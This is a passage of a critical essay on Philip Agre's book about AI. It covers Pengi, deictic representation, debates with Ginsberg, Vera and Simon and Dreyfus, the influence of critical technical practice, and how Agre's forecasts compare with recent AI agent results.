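A more serious limitation is that Pengi never processes an image; its visual system reads the answers from the game program's data. This matters for Agre's defense of markers against the charge that they are just variables. He says that a variable relates two things inside a machine, whereas a marker relates an agent to a thing in the world. In the program Chapman built, both ends of that relation were inside a machine. Pengi therefore shows that a small network can choose sensible actions if vision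 supplies the right aspects, but leaves open how hard it is to supply them. Chapman acknowledges this limitation in his account of Sonja, a larger successor that also takes advice from a person. The theory requires the agent to divide the world into objects itself, but in Sonja simulated machinery mostly does this, and Chapman says that it "cheats".

### Agre's verdict

Agre's own main criticism of Pengi concerns its point of view. He had already noted in the dissertation that Pengi can always see the whole board and never has anything behind it. By the time of the autobiographical essay, he considered this a confusion inherited from conventional AI. Pengi has no body and sees its world from above, as if from infinitely far away. It is not really located anywhere, so anything on the screen might matter at any moment. It also cannot leave a bee somewhere and expect to find it there later.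 It has to track individual objects by following them across the screen, which Agre compares to RA's reliance on the names of its blocks. He concluded that Pengi was not the clear alternative he and Chapman had hoped for, though he did not regard it as a failure.

The hardest part of writing Pengi was sharing the visual operators among all the things it had to watch. In 1988 Agre found this encouraging, because keeping track of the bees is also what makes the game hard for people. His later interpretation seems better. As he pointed out at the time, people in ordinary life can keep things in a pocket or a special place, which a Pengo player can't do. The game was therefore a poor test of a theory about how people rely on familiar surroundings, though it may have been a good test of improvisation.

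### When it matters which one it is

Suppose you have two identical suitcases, and your medicine is in one of them. While you are carrying that one, you can pick it out by its relation to you. If you put both down and leave the room, you won't be able to tell which one it is from its role or appearance when you come back.

Agre answers that people are bad at this too. He suggests choosing one monster in a video game and trying to keep track of it, which he says is nearly impossible. When identical things matter individually, people mark them or put them in special places. If you tie a ribbon to a suitcase, for example, you can find it by how it looks. An object that already looks distinctive doesn't need a mark, and Agre says he would recognise his own cup if somebody moved it.

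This is a good account of how people cope, but you tie the ribbon because you understand that the suitcases are two different things and will remain so while you are away. It is hard to see how a purely deictic scheme could represent this. Agre grants that people sometimes need to express an object's unique identity, and thinks they use natural language, among other resources, to do it. He also cites the psychologist Jean Piaget, who held that children come to understand objects as permanent by dealing with the same object in many different ways. The theory might be extended along these lines, but Pengi doesn't implement this. Chapman says in a footnote that cases like that of the suitcases are rare and need more complex schemes.

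They are probably rare in kitchens. They are more common with people, since it matters which twin you lent money to, even if you can't tell the twins apart.

### Ginsberg's objection

In *Universal Planning* (1989), Matthew Ginsberg argued against systems that look up what to do instead of working it out. He mainly criticized Marcel Schoppers's proposal for *universal plans*, which specify in advance what an agent should do in every possible situation. He thought that Agre and Chapman were using an approximate universal plan.

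Ginsberg objected that a table of responses would be too large, because it needs an entry for every combination of sensor readings. An agent with 20 on/off sensors can receive about a million combinations, and one with 40 about a trillion. Replacing the table with a circuit does not help in general, because there are vastly more ways of assigning actions to readings than there are small circuits. Ginsberg concluded that an agent must do some reasoning when it acts.

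Chapman (1989) made two replies in *Penguins Can Make Cake*. The first was that the argument applies only to arbitrary assignments of actions to readings. The same reasoning would prove that vision and business data processing are impossible, but both are possible because their inputs are highly structured. The second was that Pengi responds to more than its current readings, since its markers preserve some information from one moment to the next.

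Chapman also wrote a program, Blockhead, to solve a problem that Ginsberg had suggested was too hard for this approach. The task is to stack lettered blocks so that they spell "fruitcake". Chapman made it more general by having Blockhead copy any stack it was shown. Blockhead first marks the bottom block of the original stack. It then finds another block with the same letter, moves anything on top of that block to the table, and adds the block to the copy. Then it moves the marker up one block and repeats. Chapman's demonstration used 45 blocks, which can be arranged in about 10<sup>56</sup> ways, and the central system had 152 gates. The number of arrangements doesn't matter, because Blockhead never has to identify the blocks it clears away.

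Chapman seems right that the counting argument doesn't rule out systems like Pengi. But Blockhead also lends some support to Ginsberg's conclusion. It reaches its answer by looking many times and keeping intermediate results in its markers, which is a kind of reasoning at the time of action, though much simpler than planning. And Blockhead is small because Chapman had found the structure of the problem beforehand. Chapman conceded that Pengi was specific to its game, did not improve with practice, and could not cope with some new situations, but he thought an ability to learn might fix all three.

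### Deictic representation and learning

Chapman reports that a program he wrote to learn a different video game, WOMBAT, did not work. He also guessed that visual operators like Sonja's would be hard to learn to use. The meaning of an operator's result often depends on what the program had just requested and where its markers were, so a learner would have to learn those dependencies too.

*The Thing That We Tried Didn't Work Very Well* (Finney, Gardiol and Oates, 2013, first published in 2002) tested deictic representation in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from rewards. Researchers expected it to help, because a program that ignores the identities of objects should be able to apply what it learns more widely. The paper compared two deictic representations with a simple objective one in a small blocks world, and found that the deictic ones made learning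 worse. Chapman's guess may be part of the explanation. A program that sees only what it has marked must learn where to look as well as what to do, and two situations that call for different actions may look the same to it.

A later experiment was more favourable to deictic representation. The program in *Learning Symbolic Models of Stochastic Domains* (2011) learned rules for predicting how its actions would affect a pile of simulated blocks. Its rules could include deictic references, which pick out an object by its relation to the action, such as the block underneath the one that the hand is lifting. When the researchers removed these references, the program learned only a few unreliable rules, and the planner that used them took no actions.

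The two results are compatible, because the experiments used deictic representation for different purposes. Finney and colleagues used it to describe the situation to a program that was learning what to do. In the later experiment, it was a compact way to write general rules, which a planner used to look up to four steps ahead. The later result supports Agre's claim that picking things out by their relations is useful, but the program also simulated the future before acting, which is the method he wanted to replace.

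## How the book was received and how its claims have held up

Agre described how AI researchers had responded to his work in the autobiographical essay *Toward a Critical Technical Practice*. The essay came out in the same year as the book, so it covers the response to his programs and papers from the previous decade. By then many researchers had cited the 1987 paper in which he and Chapman introduced Pengi. In *Double Binds and Double Blinds*, a 2015 paper on critical approaches to designing technology, Khovanskaya, Baumer and Sengers write that the Pengi paper started a new area of AI research and was later recognized as the most important paper at the 1987 conference. They also write that AI researchers adopted its technique but not its criticism, and that the field eventually returned to its usual practices, to Agre's frustration.

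Agre suggests that the paper was cited partly because its ideas about acting in changing situations happened to suit the US military, which was becoming interested in autonomous battlefield robots under its Strategic Computing Initiative. ARPA, the military's research agency, and the AI community soon agreed that autonomous agents were important, with little help from Agre or Chapman. Agre wonders whether changes in military thinking influenced his work, or at least made his laboratory more willing to tolerate it, but says he cannot know. Military interest plausibly explains some of the paper's popularity. It explains less well why the paper's criticism was overlooked, since a funder who wanted improvising robots had no obvious reason to object to a short discussion of Descartes.

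Agre blamed that partly on the field's vocabulary, which was so loose that colleagues could call almost any proposal nothing new. He thought they would be partly right, but that it would take a lot of work to find out where. He and Terry Winograd had each argued in print that the other's technical ideas were less new than they sounded, and Agre decided that both of them were right. He conceded that his programs were small technical steps, but he wanted people to judge the philosophical analysis as a separate contribution.

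He gives four reasons why it is hard to create an alternative to AI's standard methods.

1. Researchers cannot easily become aware of everything they assume, because the assumptions are in their metaphors and their conventions for writing papers as well as in their technical methods.
2. Someone who has a different intuition still has to turn it into a new kind of artifact, or a new way of building one.
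3. Colleagues can then describe the new method as a version of something they already do.
4. Any worthwhile system needs several methods that work together, so the inventor has to borrow existing ones. In a phrase from the printed essay that Khovanskaya and colleagues quote, these may "distort the novel method back toward the traditional mechanisms".

Agre began by believing in revolutions. Mentalism seemed to be the single principle underneath AI's problems, so he thought he could throw it out, along with everything built on it, and start again. He admits that he caused bad feeling by pressing Heidegger on people who did not want to hear about him. By 1997 he thought researchers should diagnose one impasse at a time, revise their ideas, and continue until they reached a more instructive impasse. They would have to do this in a community, alongside colleagues whose views they might consider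 wildly mistaken. Agre found that the hardest part, and said it was probably no longer his own path.

This seems a sensible retreat, but it makes the influence of critical technical practice harder to measure. If someone successfully diagnosed an impasse, everyone else would probably see the result as ordinary incremental progress.

### Two kinds of reader

Spinuzzi (2007), in *Reading :: Computation and Human Experience*, reviewed the book on his blog ten years after it appeared. Agre warns that his own programs rest on bogus assumptions. Spinuzzi at first took this for "proactive damage control", but came to think that Agre was trying to prevent a misreading. He found the book instructive as a series of developing case studies, though he was neither a philosopher nor an AI researcher and sometimes felt he was "listening in on someone else's conversation". He also thought the book was narrow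 and hard to apply beyond AI and software. That criticism is fair for the chapters on Life and RA, but people in other fields did find uses for the discussion of metaphor.

Some AI researchers were much less friendly to Agre's movement, called *situated action* because it explained behaviour through an agent's dealings with its surroundings. Sengers (1999), in *Practices for a Machine Culture*, describes a 1994 *AI Magazine* opinion piece by Patrick Hayes, Kenneth Ford and Neil Agnew. They told a fable about two healthy babies, Representation and Science, whose careless new nannies stood for situated action and radical social constructivism. They presented constructivism as the belief that all science is arbitrary, and complained of "concepts from fringe neurology, sociology, ethnomethodology, and political theory". Sengers, who was working to combine AI with cultural studies, thought the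 tone ruled out any productive discussion. But she also reports that they acknowledged some good ideas in the new approach, which fits Agre's impression that AI could accept his techniques more easily than the theory that came with them.

### Two opposed objections

Alonso Vera and Herbert Simon, one of the builders of GPS, made a more serious case against situated action. In *Situated Action* (1993), they argued that the movement's programs were "thoroughly symbolic" and so not an alternative to symbolic AI.

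Their argument depends on what a symbol is. They define it as a pattern that a system can compare with other patterns and that designates something, such as an object, another symbol or a movement. A symbol system has a memory for such patterns and processes that connect them with the senses and muscles. It doesn't have to plan. Something it sees may call up one symbol, which calls up another that stands for an action, and the system then acts. The symbols can be unconscious and don't have to be words.

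Pengi seems to meet Vera and Simon's definition of a symbol system, because the result of a visual operator designates something in the game, such as a nearby bee, and leads to a movement of the joystick. Agre replied to them in *The Symbolic Worldview* (1993), published in the same issue of *Cognitive Science* as their paper. His later complaint about elastic vocabulary also applies to their definition, which is broad enough to cover nearly all working programs.

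Another AI researcher, William Clancey, responded in a paper also called *Situated Action* (Clancey, 1993). The paper opens with a section on a "category error" about symbols inside and outside, presumably the error of treating patterns in a machine or a brain as the same kind of thing as the words and diagrams that people use.

The point about definitions does little to weaken Agre's case. He never said that Pengi had no representations, and deictic representation is a theory of what they are like. Calling agents symbolic whether or not they keep a model of their world also doesn't settle whether they should keep one. Vera and Simon's other point is more damaging. To the extent that situated programs really did have limited symbols and representations, they thought, these programs had "doubtful prospects for extension to complex tasks". Vera and Simon could cite 35 years of symbolic programs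 that simulated human thinking in many areas, while Agre's examples were limited to a video game and some blocks.

In a 2007 paper that Masís discusses, Hubert Dreyfus credited Agre with understanding Heidegger's account of equipment better than he had himself. Dreyfus had thought of equipment as objects that have a function. He learned from Agre to see it as a set of invitations to act, as when a door draws someone to go through it. But he thought Agre had lost this insight when programming Pengi. When an ice cube gets close to the penguin, a rule dictates the response, and the program has no skill and learns nothing. Dreyfus concluded that Agre "finesses rather than solves the frame problem". The frame problem is how an agent can tell what is relevant when its situation changes, and Pengi's designers had decided in advance what would be relevant.

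Masís goes further and doubts that anyone could program what Heidegger was describing. For Heidegger, a human being is not an entity with a given set of properties, because people partly have to make their own existence. Masís infers that this existence is not a program that hardware could run. He also thinks Agre read Heidegger too selectively and quotes a lecture in which Heidegger denied ever claiming that the essence of man is knowing "how to handle knives and forks or use the tram".

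Masís's objection is harder to answer than Dreyfus's, but also harder to test. Dreyfus named particular things that Pengi lacked, so someone could try to build a program that had them. If openness is by definition something no program can have, then nothing a program does could count against Masís's objection. Agre could have replied to both that his claims were modest. He wrote in the book that "Pengi does not understand what it is doing", and Dreyfus acknowledged that Agre had never claimed to be making progress towards building a human being.

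These critics largely agreed about Pengi. Vera and Simon considered it, and programs like it, a continuation of symbolic AI, and Dreyfus thought it had turned lived relevance into objects and rules, much as symbolic AI did. They disagreed mainly about whether this was a fault. Agre's own view was close to both, since he concluded that Pengi was not the clear alternative he and Chapman had hoped for.

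### What others did with critical technical practice

Agre's general method had more influence than his programs, mostly outside mainstream AI. Sengers took it from the book and reduced it to three steps. The researcher finds a metaphor underlying a technical field, thinks of its opposite, and builds something based on the opposite. In her example, the metaphor is the disembodied mind, its opposite is the embodied agent, and the result is Rodney Brooks's robots.

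This is easier to follow than Agre's own advice, but it leaves out much of what worried him. He thought the opposite metaphor would have margins too, and that old assumptions would return with the borrowed methods. Brooks's robots are also a little unfortunate as an example, since he built them with much less philosophy.

Sengers called her own version *cultural informatics*. She thought AI produced agents that were clever and useful but not convincingly alive, and she traced this to scientific traditions that distrust subjective experience. According to *Michael Mateas responds* (Mateas, 2004), people watching autonomous agents often couldn't make sense of their behaviour, so Sengers used cultural theory to question the ideal of autonomy itself, and then designed agents as a means of communication between a designer and an audience. This follows Agre's pattern closely, since a recurring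 technical failure led her to question an assumption and then to build a different kind of program.

Mateas also worked from the book, and quotes its statement that a critical technical practice would "embrace the impossibility of foundations". His own practice, Expressive AI, combines AI research with art. In *Terminal Time*, which he made with two collaborators, a program generates ideologically biased historical documentaries in response to the audience's reactions. Mateas insists that the work must go beyond criticism and produce knowledge other AI researchers can recognise. He describes critical technical practice as being in a continuous state of revolution, which is nearly the opposite of what Agre concluded in the companion essay.

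Critical technical practice spread further in human-computer interaction, the field that studies how people use computers. According to Khovanskaya and colleagues, Paul Dourish named it as a major inspiration for his influential book *Where the Action Is*. Sengers and others extended it into *reflective design*, which uses critical reflection at every stage of a technology's design and use, not only when the work reaches an impasse.

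Khovanskaya and colleagues draw on both the book and the essay, and they use Agre's fourth reason to explain a difficulty in their own field. One of their cases is Affector, a video link between two friends' offices that altered the picture according to sensor readings, to give each friend a sense of the other's mood. Its makers rejected the usual idea that a system has one correct interpretation, and they designed, used and evaluated it themselves. But they also wanted to show their colleagues that such a system could be evaluated rigorously, so the two users kept diaries and a third collaborator acted as an external evaluator. Another group invented "cultural probes" to undermine claims to objectivity in studies of users, but other researchers soon turned the probes into a more conventional way of gathering data.

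These cases are good support for Agre's account of how a field absorbs its critics. They also suggest that the danger of being absorbed depends on the field. Khovanskaya and colleagues think it is smaller in human-computer interaction because that field already has a community with critical training, so not all reviewers are committed to mainstream methods.

Berry (2025) invokes Agre in proposing a way for scholars in the humanities and social sciences to use large language models while keeping the critical reflection that the humanities value. Agre's original proposal was for the people who built the technology to do the reflecting. In January 2026, Masís reissued his study of Agre, which still presents AI as a form of philosophy expressed in mathematical form.

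### The forecasts

In the introduction, Agre claims that until someone diagnoses AI's deep troubles, any new initiative in the field will inevitably reproduce them in new and obscure forms. He also claims that technical work needs advances in critical self-awareness to progress.

AI has progressed a great deal since then. In *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), Mazeika and colleagues gave AI agents freelance projects that people had been paid to do, and counted how often the result was at least as good as a professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for its newest model.

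The claim about self-awareness looks wrong if progress means getting more work done. Khovanskaya and colleagues observed in 2015 that critical technical practice had not had the lasting influence on AI that Agre hoped for, and the field then advanced very quickly, apparently without much of it. A defender could count any rethinking of methods as critical self-awareness, including the move from writing rules by hand to learning from data, but the term would then be as elastic as "plan", and no progress could count against the claim.

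Agre had another kind of progress in mind. In a passage that Masís quotes, Agre says he aims to learn about human nature rather than solve problems for industry. We may learn very little about human nature from an agent that completes freelance projects, so the claim could still be true of that kind of progress.

The old vocabulary of planning has returned, but it is harder to say whether the old troubles have. Salvaggio (2026), in *Stochastic Flocks and the Critical Problem of 'Useful' AI*, notes that the industry describes its ideal agents as systems that "plan", carry out actions in several steps and adapt by themselves. But such an agent typically takes a step, reads the result and decides what to do next. Any plan it writes is a piece of text that it can consult, revise or ignore, which is fairly close to how Agre and Chapman thought people use plans. An admirer of Agre could therefore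 say that AI has come round to his view, while a critic could say that the agents make plans after all, and both seem accurate.

The freelance projects also don't test the problem Agre found in RA, whose symbols came already attached to the right blocks. Agents do these projects on a computer, where much of what they handle is files that already have names. Having an agent find its way around an unfamiliar kitchen would be a better test.

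The newest model still falls short on more than half of the projects, and some of those failures might have deep causes. But nobody has traced them to mentalism, and the failure rate is dropping so fast that they look more like ordinary technical difficulties. Agre expected the old problems to come back in obscure forms, which makes it very hard to show that they haven't. The evidence so far counts against the "inevitably" in his forecast, but not decisively.

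Later in the book, Agre makes a third, more specific claim in reply to a possible objection that deictic representation would produce only special-purpose devices. He says, in words that Masís quotes, that the generality AI was aiming for "simply cannot be realized". He meant generality that came from treating representation as expression, thought as search and planning as simulation. Language models don't refute him, because they get most of their range by learning from text. But he also recommended "endowing agents with the minimum of knowledge required" to explain their activity. As advice for building capable systems, this has held up poorly, since the systems that succeeded had absorbed far more knowledge than any single task needs.

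### The reading of earlier AI

Agre could be right about the AI of the 1970s and 1980s even if the forecasts were wrong. Miller, Galanter and Pribram used "Plan" in two senses and RA depended on the names of its blocks, and both findings hold whether or not language models work.

Later AI makes a rival to Agre's explanation of early AI's troubles more credible. The programs may have struggled mainly because they had too little computing power and data. If so, better metaphors would not have helped much. Pengi had the same shortages, so its designers had to supply by hand the understanding of the game that a later program might have learned. But the approach that eventually succeeded does not rely on researchers writing out a model of the world in symbols. That fits Agre's suspicion that something was wrong with doing so, although it doesn't show that the metaphor was to blame.

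The success of language models also gives little support to interactionism. A language model learns mostly from text, without a body or a daily routine, and an interactionist would hardly have recommended starting there. Such a model even looks mentalist in Agre's very broad sense of the word, since it takes in text and produces text, and people describe what happens in between as reasoning. If it is mentalist, its success counts against Agre, because he had treated impracticability as a sign that mentalism was false. A defender might reply that the text records people's involvement with the world, so the model has learned from activity after all, but by that standard almost any system that learns from people would count as interactionist.
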